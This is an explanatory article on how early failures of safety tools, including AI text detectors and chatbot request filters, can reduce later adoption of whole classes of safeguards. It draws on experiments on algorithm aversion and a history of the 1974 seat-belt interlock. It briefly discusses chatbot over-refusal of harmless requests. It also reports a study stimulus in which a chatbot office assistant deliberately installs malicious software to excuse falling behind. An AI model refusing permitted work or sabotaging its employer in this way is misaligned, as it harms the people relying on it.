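# How early failures of safety tools affect the later adoption of safeguards

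## What it means for one failed tool to discredit a class of safeguards

A safety tool is a device or program meant to prevent, detect or limit harm, such as a seat belt, smoke alarm or spam filter. In recent years, AI companies and their customers have adopted several kinds of safety software, including detectors of machine-written text, filters that block dangerous requests to a chatbot, and watermarks, which are hidden signals in text, sound or images that let software identify the source. Tools that do the same job in a similar way form a class of safeguards, whoever makes them.

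Many safety tools are immature when they go into use, meaning that nobody has yet measured their error rates and reliability under the conditions of use. Some of these tools fail in public. People in AI policy now often argue that a visible early failure of one tool makes people less willing to adopt other tools of its class later, including better ones. This loss of trust or use is called spillover. Researchers who have tested a similar tendency in experiments with AI call it algorithmic transference.

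Spillover occurs when one tool's failure leads people to reject other tools that work. For example, a hospital might turn down a working alarm because another maker's alarm failed there. Switching off the failed alarm itself is an ordinary, sensible decision, not spillover.

The idea that one failed tool can discredit a whole class is older than AI. In the 1983 edition of *Diffusion of Innovations*, the standard textbook on how new ideas and products spread, the sociologist Everett Rogers describes a broader version called "innovation negativism", in which people view all later innovations with apprehension after one fails. Rogers also retells a study of a Colombian farming community where growers put chemical fertilizer on top of their potato seed, as they had always done with cattle manure. This damaged the seed, and the growers formed a low opinion of fertilizer even though the product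 was sound and they had applied it incorrectly.

When one safety tool fails, which other tools people come to distrust depends on which ones they see as similar. Rogers writes that market researchers assume people will treat a new product much as they treat existing products that seem to resemble it. If that assumption is right, distrust will spread to the tools that users group with the failed one, even though those tools may work differently. Two text detectors that work on quite different principles can look like the same product to a teacher.

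### Four explanations of a drop in adoption

Adoption can fall after a failure without any spillover, for example because people have correctly judged the whole class to be weak. If every detector on the market relies on the same unreliable signal, a school that gives up on all of them after one scandal is right to distrust them. Rogers (2003), in *Diffusion of Innovations*, warns against assuming that every innovation should spread, since some are harmful or uneconomical and others suit some users but not others.

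People may also oppose a safeguard for other reasons, usually cost, privacy or liberty. They had these objections before the tool failed and would still have them if it had worked perfectly. For example, a truck owner who cannot afford a device may dislike it even if it never breaks down.

The remaining possibility is pretext, in which opponents who already wanted to be rid of a safeguard cite the failure because it makes a more presentable argument than their real one. Pretext is awkward to classify because it can persuade others. If a legislator with no settled view votes against a safeguard after hearing about the failure, the failure did reduce adoption, even though the people who brought it up had never trusted the tool. Researchers therefore need separate evidence for the speaker's motive and the effect on the listener.

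The right remedy depends on which explanation is correct. *The partial adoption trap* (2026), a mathematical model of why hospitals and doctors stall halfway in adopting AI, makes the same point in a neighbouring field. In that model, the remedy for a failure of trust is long contracts and binding, verifiable terms on how the gains are shared. The remedy for a failure of cost is help while the AI is being introduced, and the remedy for a cultural failure is adoption by clinical teams rather than individual doctors. Publishing a safeguard's good test results may cure spillover, but it will not help with someone who objects to the price.

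The most useful test of whether a failed tool has discredited a class of safeguards is whether adoption stayed low after engineers had repaired the fault and someone had measured the repair. A maker's announcement of an improved version gives a cautious buyer little reason to change course, so continued refusal at that stage may be good judgement. A field trial, which measures how the tool performs in ordinary use before governments require it or companies sell it widely, provides better evidence. If adoption recovers once a trial shows that the repair worked, the earlier refusal looks like a fair response to a weak tool, but if adoption stays low, that explanation is much less convincing.

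If adoption stays low after measurements show that the tool has been fixed, the cause could still be distrust spilling over from the failure, opposition on other grounds, or opponents using the failure as a pretext. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need to compare the case with a place or product that had no failure, such as another country or a similar tool. They also need dated statements showing whether opponents objected before the failure and whether they changed their argument after the repair.

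| Explanation | Adoption after a measured repair | Adoption where no similar tool failed |
|---|---|---|
| Spillover | Stays low, at least for a time | Higher |
| Correct judgement of a weak class | Recovers | May start higher, then falls as users discover the weakness |
| Opposition on other grounds | Stays low | Low as well |
| Pretext | Stays low, and opponents find a new argument | Opposition exists but uses other arguments |

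Real cases seldom fit the table neatly. Countries differ in their laws, prices and habits as well as in whether a tool failed, and two explanations can both be true. The length of a delay is weak evidence of distrust on its own. A 1975 US safety standard led truck makers to fit antilock brakes that proved unreliable, and about two decades passed before an explicit requirement for antilock brakes took effect. That delay could reflect lasting distrust or the time engineers needed to build a better brake.

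### False alarms, misses and base rates

A safety tool that sorts harmful cases from harmless ones can make two kinds of error. A false positive, or false alarm, is a harmless case that the tool flags or blocks. In chatbots this is called over-refusal, where the system refuses a harmless request because a safety measure misjudged it. A false negative is a harmful case that the tool misses. How much trouble false positives cause depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of checked cases that are actually harmful.

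Suppose a tool checks 10,000 items, of which 5% are bad. It catches 90% of the bad items and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones. That means it catches 450 of the 500 bad items and wrongly flags 95 of the 9,500 good ones. Of its 545 flags, 95 are wrong, or about 17%. A manager who has read that the tool wrongly flags only 1% of good items may be startled by this. Both figures are correct, because the 1% is a share of good items and the 17% is a share of flags.

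In general, if *b* is the base rate, *h* the share of bad items that the tool catches and *f* the share of good items that it wrongly flags, then

share of flags that are wrong = *f*(1 − *b*) / [*f*(1 − *b*) + *hb*].

With *h* at 90% and *f* at 1% throughout, the results for 10,000 items change sharply with the base rate:

| Share of items that are bad | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
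|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 50 | 1% |
| 5% | 450 | 95 | 17% |
| 0.5% | 45 | about 100 | 69% |
| 0.1% | 9 | about 100 | 92% |

The tool is identical in every row. A developer who tests it on a collection that is half good and half bad will see almost no wrong flags, but a customer who runs it where one item in a thousand is bad will find that almost all the flags are wrong. An immature tool can therefore reach the public with an accuracy figure that is honest but misleading. If engineers cut the false positive rate from 1% to 0.1% without losing any catches, the wrong flags in the 5% case fall from 95 to about 10, or 2% of all flags. However, reducing false positives often requires a stricter threshold for raising a flag, which lets more bad items through.

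In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe a program from the medical software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program appeared accurate in the company's own validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed physicians with false alerts. The model had been trained on records that showed whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics, which in practice meant that someone already suspected the illness. That clue was not yet available when a prediction would have helped. A hospital that abandoned this program had good reason to. Whether it should also refuse another company's sepsis alarm depends on whether that company made the same mistake, which a buyer can't easily find out.

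### Why a safeguard's errors are easier to see than its successes

Rogers used the term "preventive innovations" for new ideas that a person adopts now to avoid an unwanted event later. His examples include seat belts, insurance, inoculation and soil conservation, and *The diffusion of innovations perspective* (2010) adds burglar alarms. *Diffusion of preventive innovations* (Rogers, 2002) attributes their slow spread partly to delayed rewards. According to the 1983 textbook, the benefit is also hard to demonstrate because it comes at some unknown future time, and other people have little to observe.

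Hybrid seed corn is the classic success in this field of research. Every Iowa farmer in the original study first planted it on part of their land and could judge it by the harvest. By contrast, someone who installs a burglar alarm and has no burglary that year has learned very little, since most houses without alarms had no burglary either. *Recognizing the preventive quality in the adoption of innovations* (Kuperstein-Blasco and Mäkinen, 2023) describes the outcome of successful prevention as a non-event.

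False alarms probably damage a detector's reputation more than misses do. Suppose the 10,000 items in the worked example are student essays. The 95 students whom the tool wrongly accuses know that it made a mistake and have every reason to say so. The 450 whom it correctly flags don't want to advertise the fact, and the thousands of honest students whose essays pass never think about the tool. The 50 missed cases mostly stay hidden unless someone later traces them. So although the tool sorts 9,855 essays correctly, nearly everything the public hears about it concerns the other 145. Misses may do more damage when a device protects people from injury, as a brake does, because its failure to work can cause a crash.

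Rogers's account also makes spillover harder to detect, because it implies that safeguards spread slowly even when nothing has gone wrong. In 1601 the English sea captain James Lancaster gave lemon juice to the sailors on one of four ships bound for India. They stayed healthy, while on the other three ships scurvy had killed 110 of 278 men by the halfway point. The British Navy did not adopt citrus juice until 1795. Rogers attributes the delay to competing remedies, unhelpful reports from Captain Cook's voyages and the low standing of the naval physician who repeated the experiment in 1747. Seat belts reduce the risk of dying in a crash by nearly half, yet the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, noted that after 30 years of effort about a quarter of American drivers and front-seat passengers still didn't wear them in 2002. A researcher who finds slow adoption after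 a failure therefore has to show that it was slower than normal.

A preventive purpose does not always hinder adoption. Kuperstein-Blasco and Mäkinen expected the preventive value of solar power to put people off, but found the opposite. Among 284 people who answered a survey on a Finnish electricity company's website, belief in the preventive value of solar panels was the strongest predictor of intending to rent one or buy solar electricity. The respondents were volunteers reporting intentions. A rented panel also earns a small monthly credit on the bill, whereas a text detector or content filter gives its owner no such regular sign that it is working.

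### The argument in current debates about AI

*We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (Luo, Arora and Guirado, 2026) discusses programs in which many AI agents stand in for a population so that officials can rehearse a policy. Officials who back such a pilot spend political capital, and the paper warns that if the pilot fails or causes harm, the damage to reputations can make wider adoption difficult or impossible. Its historical example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, after which opposition to nuclear power rose and public opinion took more than forty years to recover. An article in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, draws the same parallel and warns that AI innovation could lose its "social license" after one large incident. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes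 avoiding backlash among its reasons for building a trusted AI ecosystem.

Three Mile Island is weak evidence for spillover between safeguards. A reactor produces power but also creates risk, so the public may have drawn a fair conclusion about that risk from the accident. People had also opposed nuclear power over its cost and waste well before 1979. Luo and colleagues did not compare the United States with any other country.

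Other researchers limit their claims to the tool that failed. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a review of how people and AI systems work together, reports that users may reject an otherwise accurate system after seeing it fail once. In *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)*, Saha, Yu and Wang (2026) reviewed 100 studies of young people and AI and warn that repeated false alarms may lead people to stop trusting or using a safeguard. They also found 80 pairings of a risk with a countermeasure. In half of these, the countermeasure had only been proposed. Researchers had evaluated the countermeasure in only 14 of the 80, often for technical accuracy rather than protection from harm. Without a measurement of how well a tool first worked, researchers cannot tell how much a later repair improved it.

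In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024), who discloses that he is married to the president of the AI company Anthropic, argues that companies should release imperfect risk management practices early, label them as preliminary and revise them often, as they do with their products. His main examples are "if-then commitments", in which a company promises certain protections if its models reach certain capabilities. He argues that mature risk management for AI could take decades, while the systems that need it are arriving much sooner. Holding a safeguard back until it works well might prevent an early failure that does lasting damage, but it could also leave those systems without it.

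Much of the disagreement is about how long people hold a first version's failures against its successors. Early release does less harm if they judge each version on its own record. Karnofsky accepts that premature regulation could be badly designed and obstruct progress. He treats a mandate, a legal requirement to install or use a safeguard, differently from a voluntary practice, because a company can rewrite its own policy as it learns, while every change to a law means a new political fight. He therefore suggests laws that set broad requirements, such as third-party audits, and leave the details to the companies.

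## Experiments on how people generalise from one failure

Researchers have run two main kinds of experiment on how people react when an algorithm fails. In one, people watch an algorithm make mistakes and then decide whether to keep using it. In the other, they learn that one algorithm has failed and then judge a different one. Only the second kind directly tests for spillover from one algorithm to another, but the first helps to explain why an early failure can so strongly discourage people from using the tool that failed.

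### Judging a second algorithm after the first one fails

The most detailed evidence on spillover comes from *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023), which reports 13 preregistered experiments with 3,724 participants. In the first, 205 people read a news story, based on a real case, about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose state-funded home care fell from 56 hours a week to 32. Half read that an algorithm had made the decision, and half that a person had. They then rated how likely another algorithm, or another person, doing the same job in Kentucky was to make wrong calculations, from 1 (unlikely) to 7 (likely). The average was 5.32 for the second algorithm and 4.84 for the second person.

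Longoni and colleagues call this gap algorithmic transference. It appeared again when they changed the job and the participants:

| Job of the algorithm or official | Participants | Second algorithm | Second person | Effect size (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disability benefits | 205 online workers | 5.32 | 4.84 | 0.36 |
| Social security benefits | 300, matched to the US population | 4.81 | 4.30 | 0.35 |
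| Detecting benefit fraud | 202 with a computing or high-tech background | 5.30 | 4.78 | 0.34 |
| Unemployment benefits | 502 online workers | 5.44 | 4.77 | 0.55 |
| Aid to poor families | 201 parents and expectant parents | 5.24 | 4.24 | 0.63 |
| Monitoring for child abuse | 200 | 5.42 | 4.45 | 0.99 |

The effect size *d* is the gap between the two averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. If you picked one person from each group at random, the one who had read about the algorithm would give the higher rating about 60% of the time with a *d* of 0.35, and about 76% of the time with a *d* of 0.99. The largest effect came from the job that most resembles a safety tool, but one study with 200 participants is not enough to show that the effect is larger for safety tools than for others.

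Longoni and colleagues think the gap arises because people see algorithms as all alike. In the unemployment benefits study, participants rated how much the algorithms or officials doing this work around the country were likely to resemble one another. The average rating was 5.60 out of 7 for algorithms and 4.46 for officials, and this difference statistically accounted for about 70% of the gap in expected failure. Participants who scored well on a 16-question test on AI and algorithms generalised just as much as those who scored badly.

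A further experiment with 403 people tested the explanation by changing how similar the algorithms seemed. Some participants read that different states used different contractors and that the algorithms therefore had very little in common. Their rating of the second algorithm averaged 4.64, compared with 5.28 among participants who did not read this, and no longer differed reliably from the rating of a second person. This suggests that people will judge a better tool separately from one that failed if they know it works differently. However, participants had no reason to doubt what the researchers told them, and a customer might well doubt a salesperson who said the same thing.

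Human oversight also removed the gap between ratings of algorithms and ratings of human officials. After reading about a failed algorithm in Michigan, participants gave an average rating of 5.39 to an algorithm that would make final decisions in Ohio. The average was 4.30 when the Ohio algorithm would only assist a person who made the final decision. This was close to the 4.60 that another group gave to a human official after a human failure.

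Longoni and colleagues did not include a group that read about no failure, so none of these results can show how much the news story raised any rating. Some participants may already have expected algorithms to make more mistakes than people. The similarity experiment makes it unlikely that this explains everything, because a general dislike of algorithms should not disappear when people learn that contractors differ. The oversight result is harder to interpret, because people may think that an algorithm with a human supervisor is safer whether or not another algorithm has failed.

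The experiments also measured intended behaviour. In three studies, people who had read about an algorithm's failure were less willing to apply for a public service that used an algorithm than people in the human condition were to apply for one run by a person. The gap was about half a point to one point on a seven-point scale. In each study, the expectation that the second algorithm would fail explained only 24% to 30% of the gap. The rest had some other source, plausibly distaste for having a machine decide one's benefits, which would not be spillover from the first failure.

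### Which group takes the blame

In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025) described an ordinary day at work to some participants and a harmful act to others. In the harmful story, an office assistant deliberately installs malicious software on company equipment as an excuse for falling behind, which disrupts everyone else's work. The assistant was a chatbot for some of the 720 participants in the first study and a human for others. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how likely assistants of that type were to behave immorally.

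The harmful act raised the rating of chatbot assistants in general from 2.74 to 3.93, and that of human assistants in general from 2.67 to 3.49. The difference between the two increases was not statistically significant, so in this study people generalised from one human assistant to others about as readily as from one chatbot to others.

A second study, with 684 participants, gave the assistant a name and asked about all AIs and all humans instead of assistants. Participants' rating of how likely AIs in general were to behave immorally rose from 2.51 to 3.61 after an AI's harmful act, whereas the rating for humans in general barely changed, from 4.05 to 4.15. Manoli and colleagues call this a double standard. But participants still rated AIs as less likely than humans to behave immorally after the harmful act, and the rating for AIs rose more partly because it started lower.

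The first study may be more relevant to safeguards. A class of safeguards, like office assistants, is a narrow group defined by its job, and people in that study generalised whether the group was human or artificial. Spillover from one alarm to others may therefore have little to do with AI, and if so, older cases from transport are a reasonable place to look for it. The second study suggests that with AI, blame may also spread beyond the class to AI systems with quite different jobs. *One Bad Apple* (Richardson, Sachin and Schecter, 2024) studied this with a survey experiment involving several tasks. It found that poor performance by one algorithm made people less willing to use unrelated ones, according to a review in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026).

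Neither of Manoli's studies concerns an unintended error, such as a smoke alarm going off when someone makes toast, and people may generalise less from an error than from sabotage. The participants also gave their ratings immediately after reading a short fictional story, so the results don't show whether the effect would last a week.

People also seem to generalise less from a failure when they blame a person or a company rather than an algorithm. In another experiment by Longoni and colleagues, 299 people read that an algorithm, a person or a brand had miscalculated benefits. Their expectation that another of the same kind would fail averaged 5.14 for algorithms, 4.46 for people and 4.21 for brands. Participants mostly assumed that people had made the brand's decisions. A failure may therefore do less harm to competitors if the public remembers it as one company's carelessness than as a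 failure of detectors or filters.

### Abandoning the algorithm that failed

The best-known experiments on failed algorithms test whether people keep using the same algorithm after it fails. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to predict real outcomes, such as how well business students had done in their course. Participants could earn money for accurate predictions and had to choose whether a statistical model's predictions or a human's, usually their own, would count. Only some participants saw the model's earlier predictions alongside the correct answers before choosing.

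The model was better than the human forecasters in all five studies. In the largest, participants ranked US states by their number of airline passengers, and the model's average error was about 4 places while the humans' was about 8. *Algorithm Aversion* reports the choices in a chart, and *Reproducing the original findings*, a tutorial on replicating research, recounts them from the original data:

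| What participants had seen before choosing | Chose the model | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 145 | 267 | 54% |
| Their own predictions | 157 | 261 | 60% |
| The model's predictions | 111 | 253 | 44% |
| Both | 106 | 255 | 42% |

Overall, 57% of people who had not seen the model perform chose it over the human, compared with 43% of those who had. Across the five studies, the model outperformed the human for 83% of the people who saw both sets of predictions. In three of the four studies that allowed the comparison, even people who had seen the model outperform the human chose it significantly less often than people who had never seen it perform. Seeing the human make larger mistakes did not similarly reduce how often people chose the human.

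High expectations may be part of the reason. Participants who had seen no predictions expected the model to place about 30 of the 50 states exactly, but it placed only 6. Users who have heard exaggerated claims about an immature tool could easily overestimate it in the same way. Dietvorst and colleagues found that even people who had watched the model overestimated it, expecting about 15 exact answers. More than two in five participants still chose the model after seeing its errors, and more than two in five of the people who had seen no errors rejected it.

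Dietvorst and colleagues did not ask anyone to judge a second algorithm. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) point out in *Algorithm appreciation* that other researchers have cited the study as though it measured how often people use algorithms in general. In their own experiments, lay people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. This preference weakened when people chose between an algorithm's estimate and their own. Experienced professionals relied on algorithms less than lay people did.

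These findings are compatible, because people may start with a good opinion of algorithms and lose it when they see mistakes. A higher initial opinion also leaves room for a larger drop. But some later work has found no aversion to algorithms. In *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, Antoniou (2025) asked participants to evaluate answers to economic questions and varied what they knew about whether a human or an algorithm had written them. Participants did not systematically favour the human answers.

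Several changes make people more tolerant of an algorithm's errors. In a follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust its forecasts, even slightly. In *Adapting to the algorithm*, Liang, Sloane and colleagues (2022) told participants how accurate an algorithm was and gave them feedback on their own accuracy. Participants then used the algorithm sensibly, ignoring it on easy questions and relying on it for hard ones.

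Berger and colleagues (2021), whose work Longoni and colleagues review, found that after bad advice, people lost no more trust in an algorithm than in a human adviser if the algorithm could learn. This fits Dietvorst's earlier studies, in which participants rated humans as better than the model at learning from mistakes. If people assume that a tool can't improve, they have little reason to try a new version. Evidence that the fault has been fixed may therefore encourage people to adopt a repaired safeguard more than a high accuracy score would.

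### False alarms and the cry-wolf effect

Many safeguards give warnings rather than forecasts. People respond less to warnings after repeated false alarms, which is known as the cry-wolf effect. Researchers distinguish compliance, which means acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which means carrying on with other work while it is silent. In laboratory tests of an unreliable monitoring aid, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) found that misses mainly reduced reliance, while false alarms reduced both reliance and compliance. One would expect false alarms to reduce only compliance.

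Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) varied the share of alarms that were genuine and measured how often students responded while working on a demanding task. About 90% of the students responded to roughly the same share of alarms as were genuine, a pattern psychologists call probability matching. When half the alarms were false, for example, these students answered about half of all alarms. The remaining students tended to answer either all of the alarms or none.

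Probability matching can ruin an accurate detector. If people act on a share of flags equal to the share that are correct, and can't tell the correct flags from the wrong ones, then

share of bad items that people act on = share the tool catches × share of flags that are correct.

The tool in the earlier worked example catches 90% of bad items and wrongly flags 1% of good ones. People using it would act on about 74% of the bad items if 5% of all items are bad, but on only about 7% if 0.1% are.

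Some evidence of the same effect comes from outside the laboratory. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared American tornadoes that struck areas with different records of false warnings. They estimated that a one-standard-deviation increase in the share of an area's warnings that were false raised expected deaths by 12% to 29%. The study was observational, so the areas may have differed in other ways, but it measured deaths rather than opinions, among people who had lived with the warnings for years.

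The cry-wolf effect, in which people ignore an alarm that is usually wrong, is not in itself spillover, because they have judged that alarm fairly, even if the result is dangerous. False alarms also do not always end a tool's use. Airlines kept some cockpit warning systems that gave many false alarms.

### Early failures and the recovery of trust

An early failure could do more harm than a late one because users have no record of successes to weigh against it. The evidence partly supports this. In *Impact of Robot Failures and Feedback on Real-Time Trust* (Desai et al., 2013), people operating a partly autonomous robot reported their trust both during the run and afterwards. Early drops in reliability reduced trust during the run, but the questionnaire at the end did not show the loss. A study that measures trust only at the end can therefore miss the damage from an early failure.

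Expertise may affect whether an early failure lowers a person's trust in a system. Nourani, King and Ragan (2020) varied whether people encountered an AI system's errors early or late. Early errors lowered the trust of participants who knew the subject, and their trust stayed lower as they kept using the system. Novices tended to rely on the system too much because they couldn't recognise its errors. This matters because organisations often ask expert users for advice before buying a safeguard.

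By contrast, Biswas and colleagues review experiments in which people give the most weight to the latest evidence they have seen. If people generally did this, a run of good results would soon outweigh a bad launch. Whether early or recent evidence counts more seems to depend on the task and on how people receive the evidence, so there is no general figure for how much more an early failure matters than a later one.

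Biswas and colleagues' own experiment provides some evidence about the speed of recovery. They had 240 people work with one simulated AI on grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images, and fixed its accuracy at a different level for each task. Participants carried their opinions from one task to the next. Each extra 10 points in a person's estimate of the AI's accuracy at the end of one task went with an extra 3 to 4 points in their estimate at the start of the next. Within a task, people revised their estimates in the right direction but only about half as far as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, requires.

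Suppose a user thinks a repaired tool is right 60% of the time, and holds this opinion as firmly as if it rested on ten past cases, six of them correct. The tool then gets the next ten cases right. Under Bayes' rule, the user's new estimate is 16 out of 20, or 80%, while a user who updates half as far reaches only 70%. Trust would therefore lag behind performance for some time after a repair, even in someone with no grudge against the tool.

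The same caution should slow the loss of trust after a failure, which seems to conflict with algorithm aversion. Both results may hold, because one concerns beliefs and the other concerns choices. In Dietvorst's largest study, seeing the model perform lowered average confidence in it by only about 0.4 points on a five-point scale. Many participants had probably been almost undecided between relying on the model and relying on themselves, so a small loss of confidence was enough to change their choice.

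All of these experiments cover short periods. Biswas's participants, for example, made 30 decisions each. Chacon, Kausel and Reyes (2022) note in *A longitudinal approach for understanding algorithm use* that most research on algorithm use has looked at people at a single point in time. These experiments can't show whether a public failure still affects adoption five years later, which is the question that matters most for a class of safeguards.

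### From the laboratory to the institution

Most participants in these studies were students or paid online survey respondents, but committees, companies and legislatures decide whether to adopt a safeguard. Technical knowledge alone probably doesn't prevent spillover in these bodies. In Longoni's study of people with a computing or high-tech background, the effect was about as large as in the sample matched to the US population.

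Yu, Talwalkar and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?*, distinguish between an organisation's decision to buy an AI tool, an employee's decision to consult it regularly, and how far the employee follows its output. Experiments on algorithm aversion mostly measure something close to the third. Yu and colleagues also reviewed ten papers on adoption by organisations. The recurring factors included problems with data in all ten papers, a lack of suitable rules and governance in five, and savings of money or time in four. Failure of an earlier tool is not among the recurring factors they list. Spillover may matter less to organisations than the laboratory results suggest, although the researchers whose papers they reviewed may not have asked about it.

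Yu and colleagues also interviewed 16 people who worked in medicine, law, journalism and the public sector, or had studied them closely. One said that using ChatGPT for legal work had become "a little shameful". Another pointed out that an algorithm's mistake is harder to explain than a colleague's, which people can at least put down to carelessness. An official who approves a second tool after the first has failed in public runs this kind of personal risk, even if they believe the second tool works, whereas participants in an experiment do not. The interviews also contain some evidence that attitudes can recover, as people in all four fields described growing more positive about AI tools as they used them, especially when their organisation supported the tools.

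Majority voting can amplify a small change in individual opinion. If nine committee members vote independently and each has a 57% chance of supporting a tool, a majority approves it about 67% of the time. If each has a 43% chance, that falls to about 33%. The 57% and 43% are the rates of support in Dietvorst's largest study. Real committee members, such as those deciding whether a university should keep a text detector, discuss the evidence and influence one another. This could weaken the effect if someone brings good trial data, or strengthen it if someone brings a newspaper story.

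These experiments also differ from decisions about safeguards in the alternatives available. Dietvorst's participants could always turn to a human forecaster, and Longoni's research compared an algorithm with an official doing the same job. An organisation that rejects a content filter or a monitor may have no human alternative, because nobody could read every message that passes through the system. Some organisations will therefore keep a tool they distrust. Others will go without any protection, and we can't estimate how many from experiments in which a person is always available to do the work.

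## The seat-belt ignition interlock, 1973 to the present

The seat-belt ignition interlock has a record of more than fifty years, far longer than any of the experiments. The device kept a car from starting until the people in the front seats had buckled up, and carmakers had to fit it to almost all 1974 models sold in the United States. It raised belt use sharply, but so many drivers resented it that Congress banned the requirement about a year after it took effect, and part of that ban is still in force.

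### How the interlock worked

US federal rules had required seat belts in new cars since the late 1960s, but only about 12% to 15% of people wore them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) therefore wanted "passive restraints", such as air bags and automatic belts, which work without any action by the occupant. According to the National Academies, the public and politicians reacted badly, partly because these systems were still at an early stage. From January 1972 NHTSA let carmakers install a warning light and buzzer instead, and nearly all of them did. Owners soon found ways to silence the buzzer, such as buckling the belt and tucking it behind the seat, or knotting it so that it stayed pulled out.

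The interlock closed these loopholes by letting the engine start only if someone first sat down and then buckled the belt or pulled it out more than four inches. Leaving the belt buckled from the day before no longer worked. If anyone in front unbuckled during the trip, a warning sounded. NHTSA required the device from August 15, 1973, as a stopgap until passive restraints were ready.

### One study before the launch

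NHTSA gave carmakers only six months' notice, according to a retrospective in The Detroit Bureau, a car industry news site. It had also done little testing. The Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004), a National Academies report, found only one earlier NHTSA-funded study of the interlock. In that study, Cohen and Brown compared belt use in rental cars with different equipment. Drivers wore belts on 23% of trips in cars with no reminder, about 50% in cars with a light and buzzer, and 56% in cars that also had an interlock. The difference between the last two figures was not statistically significant.

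About a third of the drivers in each group said they would disconnect the system if it were in their own car. Drivers with the more demanding systems liked them less and were more likely to say they would disconnect them.

Rental cars were a poor test of a device that owners could disable, because people are less likely to tamper with a car they have to return. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research group, had already studied privately owned 1972 cars and found that the buzzer had no significant effect on belt use. NHTSA therefore had evidence that rental cars made a reminder look more effective than it was. It also knew that many drivers expected to disable the interlock, yet it went ahead without a field trial in privately owned cars.

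### Belt use rose, then fell

The interlock worked much better on the road than the rental study had suggested. In 1975 the researcher Leon Robertson published counts of belt use at 138 sites in and around six cities:

| Model year and equipment | Drivers wearing a belt |
|---|---|
| 1972, no reminder | 23% |
| 1972, light and buzzer | 25% |
| 1973, light and buzzer | 28% |
| 1974, interlock | 59% |

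The share of drivers wearing both a lap and a shoulder belt rose even more, from 7% in 1973 models to 48% in 1974 models. A separate NHTSA study in 19 cities found that total belt use was about 28% in 1973 models and 67% in 1974 models.

Robertson's figures also suggest roughly how many people were already defeating the interlock. In 41% of the interlock cars, the driver had no belt on, although the engine should not have started. Some of these drivers may have unbuckled after setting off, but many had probably disabled the interlock or tricked it. A letter in NHTSA's files shows that at least one company tried to profit from this. The company wrote to owners of new 1974 cars calling the interlock inconvenient and unsafe, and an angry recipient in New Jersey complained that it was making money by helping people get round a good law.

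The gain did not last. A few years later, another survey found belt use of only 29.2% in 1974 models, still above the 21.1% in 1976 models, which had no interlock, according to the trade magazine Automotive Fleet. The size of the fall is uncertain because the surveys covered different places. The Transportation Research Board also concluded that belt use declined as owners disconnected or bypassed the device. Many of these owners never formed the habit of buckling up.

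### Congress bans the requirement

Complaints began within weeks. In October 1973, Ed Bobit told managers of company car fleets that the interlock had drawn the most complaints since carmakers dropped the front vent window. He was writing in *Screw Nader*, a magazine column whose title refers to the consumer advocate Ralph Nader.

Members of Congress also received a great deal of angry mail. In August 1974 the House voted 339 to 49 to end the interlock requirement, as Time's *A No to Belts and Bags* reported. The House amendment would also have ended the buzzer requirement and kept only a dashboard light. The final law, enacted in October 1974, barred NHTSA from requiring either an interlock or a buzzer that sounded for more than eight seconds. Carmakers could still install both voluntarily.

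The backlash also affected air bags, which require nothing of the driver and had no part in the interlock's problems. The new law let Congress veto any later rule that carmakers could meet with something other than seat belts. According to Time, few members seemed to realise during the House debate that their amendment would have effects beyond the interlock. Carmakers did not have to begin installing automatic protection until the 1987 models, though the interlock was not the only reason for this delay. The Reagan administration had also withdrawn an earlier passive restraint rule as part of its deregulation programme.

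NHTSA replaced the interlock requirement with a light and a chime that each lasted four to eight seconds. The Transportation Research Board found no evidence behind the choice of those times. In 1976 NHTSA published a test of the new reminder and several alternatives in 818 rental cars at the Phoenix airport. Among drivers leaving the terminal, 13.1% of those with the new reminder wore lap and shoulder belts, compared with 12.8% of those with no reminder, and the difference was not significant. The researchers found that a better system would add a light that stayed on until the driver buckled up and check that the driver sat down before fastening the belt. The minimum requirement nevertheless stayed in place for decades.

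### Faulty device or unwelcome compulsion?

One of the two main explanations for the backlash is that NHTSA required an immature tool. The seat sensors were unreliable, and many people found the belts clumsy. A sensor could mistake a bag of shopping for a passenger, for example, and keep the car from starting. The Transportation Research Board blamed inadequate field trials and poor evaluations for turning the public against the technology.

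The rival explanation is that people objected to compulsion and would have rejected even a flawless device. Good evidence supports this, some of it from before the interlock went on sale. A third of the drivers in the rental study already expected to disconnect the system, and owners of 1972 cars were already knotting their belts to defeat a device that only buzzed. Some critics of the interlock accepted a warning light but objected to the government deciding whether their own cars would start. Some complaints were also about things the interlock did by design. Unlike the truck antilock brakes of the same years, it annoyed drivers even when it worked, because they couldn't let the engine idle without buckling up.

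In a 1978 national survey, people preferred automatic crash protection by two to one over policies that would "force" them to wear belts, whether through a device or laws with fines. The word "force" probably made those policies less attractive.

NHTSA's interviews and focus groups for the 2004 report provide better evidence. The interviewers demonstrated several modern devices, including an interlock that kept the car out of gear until the occupants buckled up. More than 85% of participants thought it would be effective, but fewer than half found it acceptable. Among the small group who rarely or never wore belts, 71% called it unacceptable. They were objecting to a newer design, though some may have remembered the old one.

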